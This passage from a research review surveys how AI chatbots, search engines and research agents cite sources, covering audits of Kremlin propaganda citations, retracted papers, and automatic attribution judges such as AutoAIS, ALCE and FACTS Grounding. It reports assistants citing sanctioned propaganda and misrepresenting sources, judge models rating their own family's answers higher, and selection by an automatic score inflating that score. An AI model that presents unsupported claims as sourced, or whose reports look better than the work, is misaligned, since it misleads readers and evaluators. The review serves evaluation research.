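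Among the audits of propaganda, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) most clearly separates how often chatbots support false claims from how often they link to propaganda sites. In April 2025, working from Britain and Switzerland, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions based on known Kremlin disinformation and collected 416 responses. Twenty-one responses (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Kremlin disinformation, but only four (1%) used those links to support a false claim. Most of the others cast doubt on the claims, though about a third presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

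An earlier, widely cited report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or coding scheme, and that it grouped answers that repeated false claims with answers that flagged them as disinformation. Their own study used only 13 questions, too few to establish a general rate.

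A larger test was less reassuring. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos asked five companies' models, in English, French and German, about 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner Group, founded this fake human rights organization in 2021. *AI Manipulation*, a web page by the study's co-author Carl Miller, puts the number of responses at 3,000. In 16.6% of the responses, the model endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the source was sanctioned, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

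When asked whether processed human remains were reaching Ukrainian food warehouses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that they were. The answer would pass a test that compares it with the cited article.

The figures of 1% and 16.6% make the two studies look more contradictory than they are. Demos counted uncritical treatment as well as endorsement, and drew all its questions from a single outlet's most lurid stories, which reputable media have little reason to cover. It also tested some small models. OpenAI replied that the study used a model that the company had offered only to developers and had since retired.

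Vykopal and colleagues covered more subjects, using 100 claims that fact checkers had debunked about health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. They put each claim to four assistants in six wordings, three written as if by a user who wanted to check it and three as if by one who believed it. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the rated sources had low credibility ratings. But the assistants cited many sources at once, and 14% of conversations with GPT-4o and 15% with GPT-5 included at least one disinformation site, compared with 3.5% for Perplexity, which cited far fewer sources. GPT-5's share of low-credibility sources fell from 2.2% to 0.4% in its slower "thinking" mode.

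The wording of a question can affect which sources a chatbot cites, especially when the user asks for one side of a story. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue of 300 queries to four chatbots in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine and in 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. These figures count citations, whether or not the cited statements were false.

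#### Why the sources turn up

Alyukov and colleagues found that nearly all the links to Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. They attribute the links to "data voids", topics with so little reputable coverage that poor sources dominate the search results. They found little sign that Russian groups had succeeded in steering chatbots by flooding the web with false stories. Demos, by contrast, argues that the foundation's pages were built to look legitimate to AI search tools.

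Both explanations may be true. Planting a false story works best on a topic that nobody else has written about, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. In either case, the system can quote accurately and still mislead, because it quotes the only page it found.

### Retracted research and unsuitable sources

Journals retract papers they can no longer stand behind, for example because of errors or misconduct. The text of a retracted paper may not change, so a claim that passed the AIS test before the retraction could still pass it afterward.

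In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers, ten of them highly cited and five recently retracted. They asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic and relevant articles, then asked it to summarize the paper and say whether it had been retracted and why. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper in its overviews without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, and the research tool SciSpace did so for 8. ChatGPT 5 had the best result, completing all five tasks correctly for 8 papers, while the three tools made for research did so for none. The overview results may overstate the tools' reliability, since a tool that never found the retracted paper made no error.

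Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, wrote 93 questions asking which study had reached a particular conclusion. In each case, the study was a retracted paper on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. The questions called for retracted papers, so the errors are the answers that didn't mention the retraction, 28 from ChatGPT and 37 from Grok. DeepSeek would rank first if an evaluator counted only citations of retracted papers, because it used just one, but it invented references in 82 of its answers.

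Web access should help a tool identify retracted papers if the tool checks for retraction notices, which are usually easy to find. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that three major models running offline could rarely report that a paper had been retracted, and noted that their web versions can look it up. Several of the tools Labenbacher and colleagues tested search the web, so access alone is not enough.

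Far more citations point to sources that are merely unsuitable for the question. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten search-equipped models to 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums and evaluated 761,495 citations. They rated suitability with a grid of ten subject areas and six types of publication, so a personal blog can be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. They also checked whether each source supported the sentence that cited it and whether its purpose fitted the question.

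The grid classified the sources of 27.1% of citations as unsuitable. For 19.8% of all citations, this was the only fault, so an ordinary check of whether the source supported the claim would have passed them. The grid rates sources by type, which does not establish their accuracy, since a blog can be right where an official page is wrong. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs.

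The models also ranked differently on support than on suitability. GPT-5 misrepresented its source in 42.3% of its citations, compared with 12.3% for Claude Haiku, so an attribution score alone would put Haiku far ahead. But only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, compared with 30.1% of Haiku's.

### Rating the source as well as the claim

Rashkin and colleagues called for a separate measure of source quality. The grid from Seo and colleagues and the credibility ratings that Vykopal and colleagues used could each serve as that measure.

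Source ratings help only if they cover the unreliable sources. Vykopal and colleagues took their ratings mainly from a database of about 8,000 web domains and left unrated domains out of their percentages. In a data void, a system is likely to find new or obscure sites, which will probably have no rating.

The rating also has to apply to the document, not just the website. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that ChatGPT had cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. A list of banned domains would not have blocked it. A rating based on publication type would also give retracted papers the high mark research papers usually deserve. The rater therefore needs to know where a text came from and what has happened to it since publication.

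Even a good rating is an average over many claims. A newspaper may get 98% of its facts right, but a search about a popular misconception may bring up the one article that repeats it. Menick and colleagues note that Wikipedia also contains errors, and that no list of trusted sources could cover every claim people want to check.

Developers can apply ratings earlier, when the system chooses its sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) moves documents up or down the search results according to a fixed score for each type of source. The scores are the researchers' assumptions, and the method depends on labels that correctly identify low-credibility documents. A stricter option is to search only a vetted collection. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that such a collection is trustworthy but lacks answers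 to some questions. Declining those questions may be acceptable for a health service, but it would make a general search engine much less useful.

### Requiring independent sources

An evaluator could instead accept a claim only if several sources agree. No one then has to decide in advance which sources are good, but the sources have to be independent. Suppose each of three news outlets would print a certain false story with probability e, and let c be the probability that two of them simply copy the third. The chance that all three print it is

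$$c\,e + (1-c)\,e^3.$$

With e at 10% and no copying, this is 0.1%. If copying happens one time in five, it rises to about 2%, roughly twenty times as high. If copying happens every time, it is 10%, the same as for a single outlet.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a way to estimate how reliable sources are from how often they agree. The method collects each source's answers to the same set of factual questions and takes a majority vote on each question, weighting all sources equally at first. It then gives more weight to the sources that match the majority more often, and repeats the vote until the weights settle. This can expose a source that often contradicts the rest. But if three out of five sources carry copies of the same false reports, the false answers win the first vote, and the method then gives those three sources more weight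 and the two accurate ones less.

Models that judge evidence can make this mistake too. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) tested 13 open-weight models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible sources' claim reversed that preference.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether language models judging claims discount copied reports when told about the copying. Some of the claims were false ones about invented people, so the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. As the number of reports rose from one to three, two small open models accepted far more of these false claims, and a note that all the reports came from one source made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such information into account. The researchers supplied that information, but on the open web a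 model would have to discover that a dozen differently worded articles all derive from one press release.

Medicine is better equipped than most fields to recognize related sources. Reviewers of clinical evidence already group papers by the trial they report, and software can use records from PubMed, a medical database, to find papers that probably share a trial. But *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models gave too much credit to several papers from the same trial, so recognizing related papers helps only if the judge also counts them as one source.

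Sources can also share an error without copying each other directly. Many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA appear on multiple websites because the writers grew up hearing them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems may add little to one another's evidence if they rely on the same model family, collection of documents or search tool.

Requiring independent sources would have helped with some of the propaganda. Nobody but the foundation had investigated its story about human remains, so a system that required a second investigation would have had to decline or report that it could not confirm the claim. The same rule would reject many true claims with only one origin, such as a census figure or the wording of a court's judgment. A hundred newspapers may print the census figure, but they all got it from the statistics office. Accepting the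 figure means trusting that office, so the rule needs an exception for reliable primary sources, and someone has to decide which sources qualify.

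## Scoring support automatically: AutoAIS and its successors

Even when evaluators agree on which sources to trust, someone still has to check whether each source supports its claim. Rashkin and colleagues' raters needed about 73 seconds for a conversational answer. If five raters each judged 1,000 answers, they would need about 100 hours in total, and they would have to repeat the work whenever a developer changed the system. AutoAIS replaces the raters with an entailment model. Gao, Dai and colleagues introduced it in *RARR*, and Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) tested how closely its scores match human ratings in *Attributed Question Answering*.

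### An entailment model in place of raters

In Bohnet and colleagues' task, a system receives a question and returns a short answer with a pointer to one paragraph in a fixed collection. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and the paragraphs from a snapshot of Wikipedia dated 13 October 2021. Unlike the live search results behind WebGPT and GopherCite, a fixed collection lets other researchers repeat the test. Five trained raters applied the AIS test to each of 1,000 answers per system, and the majority decided the result.

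AutoAIS gives an entailment model the paragraph, the question and the answer. The question is included because an answer such as "230 million years ago" is not a complete claim by itself. The model returns a probability that the paragraph supports the answer, and a probability of 0.5 or higher counts as supported. The model is a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on several collections of entailment examples.

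The table shows the best system of each kind. Retrieve-then-read systems search first and answer from what they find. Post-hoc systems have a language model answer from memory, then search for a paragraph to support the answer. The low-resource system does this with keyword search and only 64 training examples. In the last row, the language model produces both the answer and the address of a Wikipedia page. "Exact match" is the share of answers that match the dataset's reference answer, regardless of which paragraph the system cites.

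| System | Exact match (%) | AutoAIS (%) | Human AIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 41.1 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Retrieve-then-read, AutoAIS picks the paragraph | 53.3 | – | 71.4 |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 49.5 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Post-hoc retrieval, AutoAIS picks the paragraph | 49.5 | – | 59.0 |
| Low resource | 39.5 | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| Language model as retriever | 50.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 |

Answer accuracy was a poor guide to attribution here. The language model that supplied its own page addresses scored nine points higher than the plain retrieve-then-read system on exact match but almost 20 points lower on human AIS. Across all the systems, the correlation between exact match and human AIS was only 0.45.

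Part of the gap arises because exact match rejects some good answers. When asked when Clemson University last won the national football championship, a system answered 2018 and cited a paragraph that lists the 2018 title, but the reference answer is 2016. Similarly, "China" fails as an answer to where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from, because the reference answers are England and the East India Company.

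The rest comes from correct answers that cite the wrong paragraph. Two retrieve-then-read systems gave identical answers, so both had an exact match score of 53.3%. One always cited the top search result, and 51.0% of its answers passed the human AIS test. The other cited the highest-ranked paragraph that contained its answer, and 63.3% passed.

### Why averages agree better than single verdicts

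The correlation between AutoAIS and human AIS across systems was 0.96. For single answers, Bohnet and colleagues report only that the correlation was "much lower and more variable", and they warn against reading much into an individual score.

A judge can be unreliable on single answers and still rank systems well. Let h be the share of a system's answers that people would pass, f the share of unsupported answers that the judge wrongly passes, and m the share of supported answers that it wrongly fails. The system's automatic score is then

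$$h(1-m) + (1-h)f = f + (1-f-m)\,h.$$

Suppose f and m are both 20%. Systems with human scores of 30%, 50% and 70% get automatic scores of 38%, 50% and 62%. One verdict in five is wrong, yet the automatic scores rise in a straight line with the human ones, so the correlation is perfect.

This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every system, and Bohnet and colleagues' results suggest that AutoAIS's were not. Constant error rates can't widen the gap between two systems, because 1 − f − m can't be more than 1, but AutoAIS widened some gaps. Human raters put the plain retrieve-then-read system 17 points above the low-resource one, while AutoAIS put it 24 points above.

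AutoAIS seems to have penalized systems that used keyword search. Two post-hoc systems that differed only in their search method had nearly equal human scores, 46.9% with keyword search and 47.4% with a neural search model, but their AutoAIS scores were 39.9% and 44.2%. The correlation of 0.96 is high, but it comes from systems whose human scores ranged from 26% to 66%, and systems that far apart are much easier to rank than two versions of the same system.

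### When the metric also picks the source

Two systems in the table have no AutoAIS score. They retrieved 50 paragraphs, ran AutoAIS on all of them, and cited the one with the highest score. This raised the human ratings by about six points for retrieve-then-read and three for post-hoc retrieval. Bohnet and colleagues withheld the AutoAIS scores because the metric can't independently evaluate citations that were selected using it.

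Choosing the paragraph with the highest score also selects for the judge's mistakes, much as WebGPT's best-of-64 selection could favor a misleading passage. If none of the 50 paragraphs supports the answer, and the judge wrongly passes each one with an independent probability of 2%, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The system would cite that paragraph and the same judge would score the answer as supported, but human raters would see a paragraph that doesn't support it. In Bohnet and colleagues' data, human scores for the two systems were lower than their AutoAIS scores would usually predict.

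*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) shows how selecting answers by an automatic score can inflate that score. In one system, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and software kept the one with the best automatic citation recall, meaning the share of statements that their citations fully support. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%. Recall as judged by humans rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%, so almost half of the apparent gain was false. The inflation was milder on ELI5, where recall rose 10.2 points by the automatic score and 8.9 by human judgement.

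### Citation recall and precision

Bohnet and colleagues let each answer cite one paragraph. Gao, Yen and colleagues built a benchmark, ALCE, to score longer answers in which each sentence can cite up to three 100-word passages. ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and uses the same kind of entailment model.

Write $\phi(P, s) = 1$ if the model finds that the text P supports the statement s, and 0 otherwise. Let $C_i$ be the passages that statement $s_i$ cites, joined into one text. Then

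$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \iff C_i \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1.$$

A citation c is "irrelevant" if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1.$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. An answer's citation recall is the average recall of its statements, and its citation precision is the average precision of its citations.

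Take an invented answer about a lighthouse, with three sentences and four citations.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1871 and closed in 1985. | A gives the opening year, B the closing year | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| Its lamp was visible from 20 miles away. | C gives the distance, D describes the keeper's cottage | 1 | C: 1, D: 0 |
| It is the most photographed building in the county. | None | 0 | – |
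| **Whole answer** | | **2/3 (67%)** | **3/4 (75%)** |

A and B fully support the first sentence only when combined, so both count. C supports the second sentence on its own and D contributes nothing, so D scores 0. The third sentence has no citation, so it lowers recall but not precision.

If D had also given the 20-mile distance, it would have scored 1. Gao, Yen and colleagues chose not to penalize duplicate support, because writers often cite several sources to be more convincing, and readers may want several for a claim such as medical advice.

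The rule handles partial support less well. Suppose passage A gave both years. B's score would then drop to 0, because B supports only the closing year and A is sufficient without it, although a reader might still find B useful. *ALiiCE* (2024) criticizes ALCE on this point and proposes checking citations against smaller claims within the sentence. A similar problem arises when the passages together don't fully support the sentence. If A gave only the opening year and B didn't give the closing year, both would score 0, even though A supports part of the sentence.

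The human judges in ALCE's tests gave credit for partial support, which probably helps explain why they agreed with the automatic scores less on precision than on recall. The automatic verdict matched the human one 77.6% of the time on precision and 85.1% on recall. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.525 for precision and 0.698 for recall.

As with AIS, a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying its source, so ALCE scores fluency and correctness separately. Correctness can also rise while citation quality falls. When ChatGPT answered ELI5 questions from memory and software then attached the best matching passage to each sentence, the answers contained 18.6% of the claims that the benchmark looked for, and citation recall was 15.5%. When ChatGPT had five passages to read, the figures were 12.0% and 51.1%. The answers from memory were often correct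 but didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for a citation to fit.

### Unsupported and contradicted claims

AutoAIS and ALCE give the same failing mark to a claim that its source doesn't mention and to one that its source denies. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, separate the two in a framework called AttrScore. A claim s with source P gets one of three labels:

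- attributable, if P fully supports s
- contradictory, if s conflicts with what P states
- extrapolatory, if P doesn't contain enough information to settle the matter.

In one example, an answer puts German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31%, but the cited page gives 3.81%, so the claim is contradictory. In another, an answer says petrol in California reached an average of $6.34 a gallon. This claim is extrapolatory because the cited passage gives the national average and mentions that ten states had passed $5, but has no figure for California.

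An extrapolatory claim may well be true, and the remedy is to look for a better source. If a claim contradicts its source, one of the two must be wrong, and it may be the source. For example, a system that gave the correct date of 1934 for the bridge but cited the misprinted brochure would get the label "contradictory". An evaluator who sees that label knows to check both the claim and the source, whereas one who sees only a fail doesn't know that they conflict.

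Contradictions were also the hardest for automatic judges to detect. Yue and colleagues collected 242 examples from New Bing, Microsoft's AI search engine of the time, and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time overall, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 45 for contradictory claims and close to 90 for each of the other two classes. When it missed a contradiction, it most often labeled the claim attributable.

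About 31% of GPT-4's errors came from missing fine details such as numbers and dates. Another 14% involved operations such as telling "equal" from "approximately equal". One answer gave the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, while the source had $132,147, and GPT-4 passed it because the figures were "very close". Yue and colleagues counted this as a contradiction, although many readers would forgive it. A further 22% came from misunderstanding the labels. GPT-4 found too little evidence in the source for the claim that the video game GTA 6 had no official release date, even though the source mentioned that there was no official confirmation. GPT-4 also powered New Bing, so it was judging text from its own model family, which Yue and colleagues caution may have skewed the results.

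### FACTS Grounding and its judges

Prompted language models have since become a common way to judge support, partly because they can process much longer documents than the older entailment models. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding uses them to score responses to 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens.

A judge's verdicts depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* tested seven prompts on responses that people had labeled. With one prompt, GPT-4o passed 98% of the responses that people had found ungrounded. With the prompt the developers chose, it passed 32%. That prompt tells the judge to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of a source, and to quote the evidence. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. On the public half of the benchmark, the same answers by OpenAI's o1-preview scored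 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge and 50% with GPT-4o. Judges also rated their own model's answers about 3% higher on average, so the benchmark averages scores from several judges.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* introduced a second version in December 2025, which kept the same requests but used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The top score in the first version was 83.6%, but the two versions can't be compared because the judges changed. Gemini 3 Pro was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering factual questions from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but five points worse at keeping to a document. In March 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%.

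To choose the new judges, the developers compared candidates with people on 320 responses. These counts follow from the precision and recall they report.

| | People accepted (252) | People rejected (68) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash passed | 210 | 35 |
| GPT-5 passed | 183 | 22 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77% of the responses, close to the 79% that people accepted, but only because its errors largely cancelled out. It passed 35 responses that people had rejected and failed 42 that they had accepted, so nearly a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. GPT-5 caught more of the ungrounded responses but failed 69 grounded ones.

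The developers chose by averaging the F1 scores for the two classes, so that finding the rarer ungrounded responses counted as much as recognizing the grounded ones. Simple agreement would have been a bad criterion, because a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either of these two. With the first version's prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 81% of the time while passing 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses.

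These counts also show how hard it is to convert a leaderboard score into the share of responses people would accept. Averaged over the two judges, f is about 42% and m about 22%. If those rates held for every model, the formula from earlier would give a score of 42% + 0.36h. A true difference of ten points between two models would show up as less than four, and no model could score below 42%. Yet OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%. The benchmark also disqualifies evasive responses, but in the first version that lowered scores by only 1 to 5 points, so the judges must have caught a larger share of o4-mini's failures. Perhaps a response with many unsupported claims is easier to catch than one with a single slip. Working out the share people would accept requires human ratings of each model's responses.

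### How often judges and people disagree

Other recent studies report levels of agreement between automatic judges and people that range from close to very little. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compared an automatic judge with a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal research reports. Both labeled whether each source existed, whether the report represented it faithfully and whether it applied, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.82. Seo and colleagues used a single small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge for five tasks, only some of which concerned support. On samples of 200 per task, its kappa with the majority of three annotators was between 0.79 and 0.88.

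*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast judge whether sources supported individual claims. The models agreed with one annotator 80% to 90% of the time and with another 90% to 95% of the time. The annotators labeled different sets of claims, which may explain part of the difference. On 49 claims that both annotators labeled, they agreed with each other 88% of the time, so on this task the models agreed with a human about as often as another human did.

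Agreement was lower for a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 rated the chatbot's groundedness from 0 to 2. The averages were almost identical, at 1.63 for people and 1.67 for the model, but the kappa for individual answers was only 0.40. The model gave higher scores for correctness than people did, averaging 1.44 against 1.24, and the kappa fell to 0.14.

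The largest of these comparisons with human judges comes from TREC, a long-running program in which research groups test their search systems on shared tasks. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, analyzed 45 sets of answers to 36 queries from Bing users. People and GPT-4o rated each cited passage as giving full, partial or no support to its sentence. GPT-4o's prompt included a suggestion to use the "according to" test from AIS. People and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that people rated from scratch. Their ratings still ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79.

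When GPT-4o and people disagreed, GPT-4o usually found more support. People chose "no support" 2,338 times and GPT-4o 1,211 times. If partial support counts as half, the average pair scored 53% with people and 64% with GPT-4o. Comparing one system's human score with another system's automatic score would therefore favor the second by about 11 points, even if their answers were equally well supported.

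The human labels were not always better. In an answer about Taylor Swift's relationships, one statement described her relationship with the singer Joe Jonas as easier than her time with the actor Jake Gyllenhaal. The cited passage covered Gyllenhaal, but the printed extract never mentions Jonas. A human judge labelled this full support, while GPT-4o chose partial support, which seems right. To examine such disagreements, Thakur and colleagues had another person rejudge 537 pairs. That person agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original human judges (0.07). Some apparent errors by an automatic judge are therefore errors in the human labels.

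Thakur and colleagues also tried a cheaper procedure, in which people saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. Agreement with the model rose from 56% to 72%. The two procedures covered different queries, so the second set may have been easier, but people may also have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves. A developer who tests a judge against human labels made this way could easily overestimate its accuracy.

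## Citations in public search and research tools: accuracy and effect on readers

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit of publicly available tools, relied on human rather than automatic judges. It tested four services that answered questions in prose with numbered citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The researchers put 1,450 questions to each service in February and March 2023. Many were real Google queries, and others came from the ELI5 forum. The researchers submitted some of the forum questions as soon as they were posted, before any service could find the forum's replies. The set also included essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

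Thirty-four paid annotators first rated how fluent and helpful each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, then read the cited pages and applied the "According to" test from AIS. Liu and colleagues expected a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (citation precision). The answers still received high ratings, averaging 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for helpfulness. One answer included the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The cited NASA page announces that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. A reader who knows little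 about astronomy could open that page and mistakenly think it supports the claim.

The last column below shows how closely the wording of supported sentences matched the cited passage. It uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared sequences of words.

| Service | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Helpfulness (1–5) | Overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
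| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 | 28.6 |
| **Average** | **51.5** | **74.5** | **4.50** | **31.3** |

YouChat pulls the average for recall down a long way, because it often gave no citations at all. The other three services average 65%.

### Precision and perceived helpfulness

Citation precision and perceived helpfulness were negatively correlated (−0.96) across the four services. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest helpfulness rating, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest rating.

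Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying. A web page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but the sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use. A service that strays further from its sources can more easily write something that seems relevant, but it also has more chances to misstate them.

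The overlap scores only partly fit this account. Bing Chat copied the most and had the highest precision, and the correlation between overlap and precision was 0.80. But Perplexity copied the least and still came second on both precision and helpfulness, so a service can apparently paraphrase without losing much of either.

Four services are also very few for a correlation. If precision and helpfulness were unrelated, four points would still show a correlation of 0.96 or stronger, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The pattern depends on Bing Chat and YouChat at the two ends, since Perplexity scored higher than NeevaAI on both measures. Helpfulness scores span only 0.28 of a point. NeevaAI declined to answer 23% of the questions, while the others answered nearly all of them, which makes the services hard to compare. Comparing answers from the same service would be a better test of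 the copying account.

In the table, annotators gave the highest marks for helpfulness to a service whose citations supported about one sentence in nine. They rated helpfulness before looking at any sources, so a developer who relies on users' helpfulness ratings could easily overlook missing citations.

### Research agents in 2026

The services of 2023 wrote a paragraph or so, while current research agents search the web many times and write long reports with links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models in this role. The study's software splits each report into sentences, pairs each sentence with its links, and runs three checks on every pair. "Link Works" passes if the page loads. A language model judges the other two: "Relevant Content" is whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence, and "Fact Check" is whether it supports the sentence's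 facts, numbers and dates.

The table shows eight of the models. "Reports" is the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Reports (%) | Link Works (%) | Relevant Content (%) | Fact Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
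| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 94% and 100% of links worked and between 81% and 96% led to a relevant page. But Fact Check scores ranged from 39% to 77% and averaged 55%, so a little under half the time, the cited page would not support the sentence. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report at all.

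#### What "factual accuracy" measures here

Onweller and colleagues call the third measure "factual accuracy", but it measures agreement with the cited page. The judge fails a sentence if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain, even if the sentence is true. Fact Check is therefore a kind of citation precision.

The difference between the 55% and the 74.5% from 2023 does not show that citations have got worse, because the questions are harder and the scoring is stricter in ways that have little to do with the models. The judge sees one page at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both, whereas Liu and colleagues gave credit for joint support. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the software also applies it to the earlier sentences that have no link, though it may not have been meant to cover them. For the relevance check, the judge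 read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. The paper does not state whether the same limit applied to Fact Check. If it did, facts further down a long page would have counted as missing.

People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts. The main results also probably rest on 30 questions per model rather than the 130 the paper describes, because every success rate it reports is a multiple of 1/30 and several are impossible with 130 questions.

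#### Deeper search

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (individual searches and similar steps) that two of the models could make, from 2 to 150. These are the Fact Check scores at five of the seven settings.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
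| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The scores fell by an average of 42 percentage points between the shallowest and the deepest search. At every depth, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen most of the way by 50 calls and then levelled off, while GPT-5.4's fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, changed little up to 100, and then fell by another 20.

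The paper attributes the fall to information overload. A model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up facts from different pages or cite the wrong page for a fact. This seems plausible, but the scoring could account for part of the fall. A longer search gives a model more material to combine within a single sentence, and checking the sentence against one page at a time penalizes such combinations. Separating the two explanations would require judging the same sentences again with all their cited pages together.

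Whatever the cause, readers can't easily notice the change, because a quick look can confirm that a link works and that the page is on topic, and those two measures held steady.

### News answers judged by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran an audit that covered accuracy as well as sourcing. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, such as "What does NATO do?", and some added questions about their own countries.

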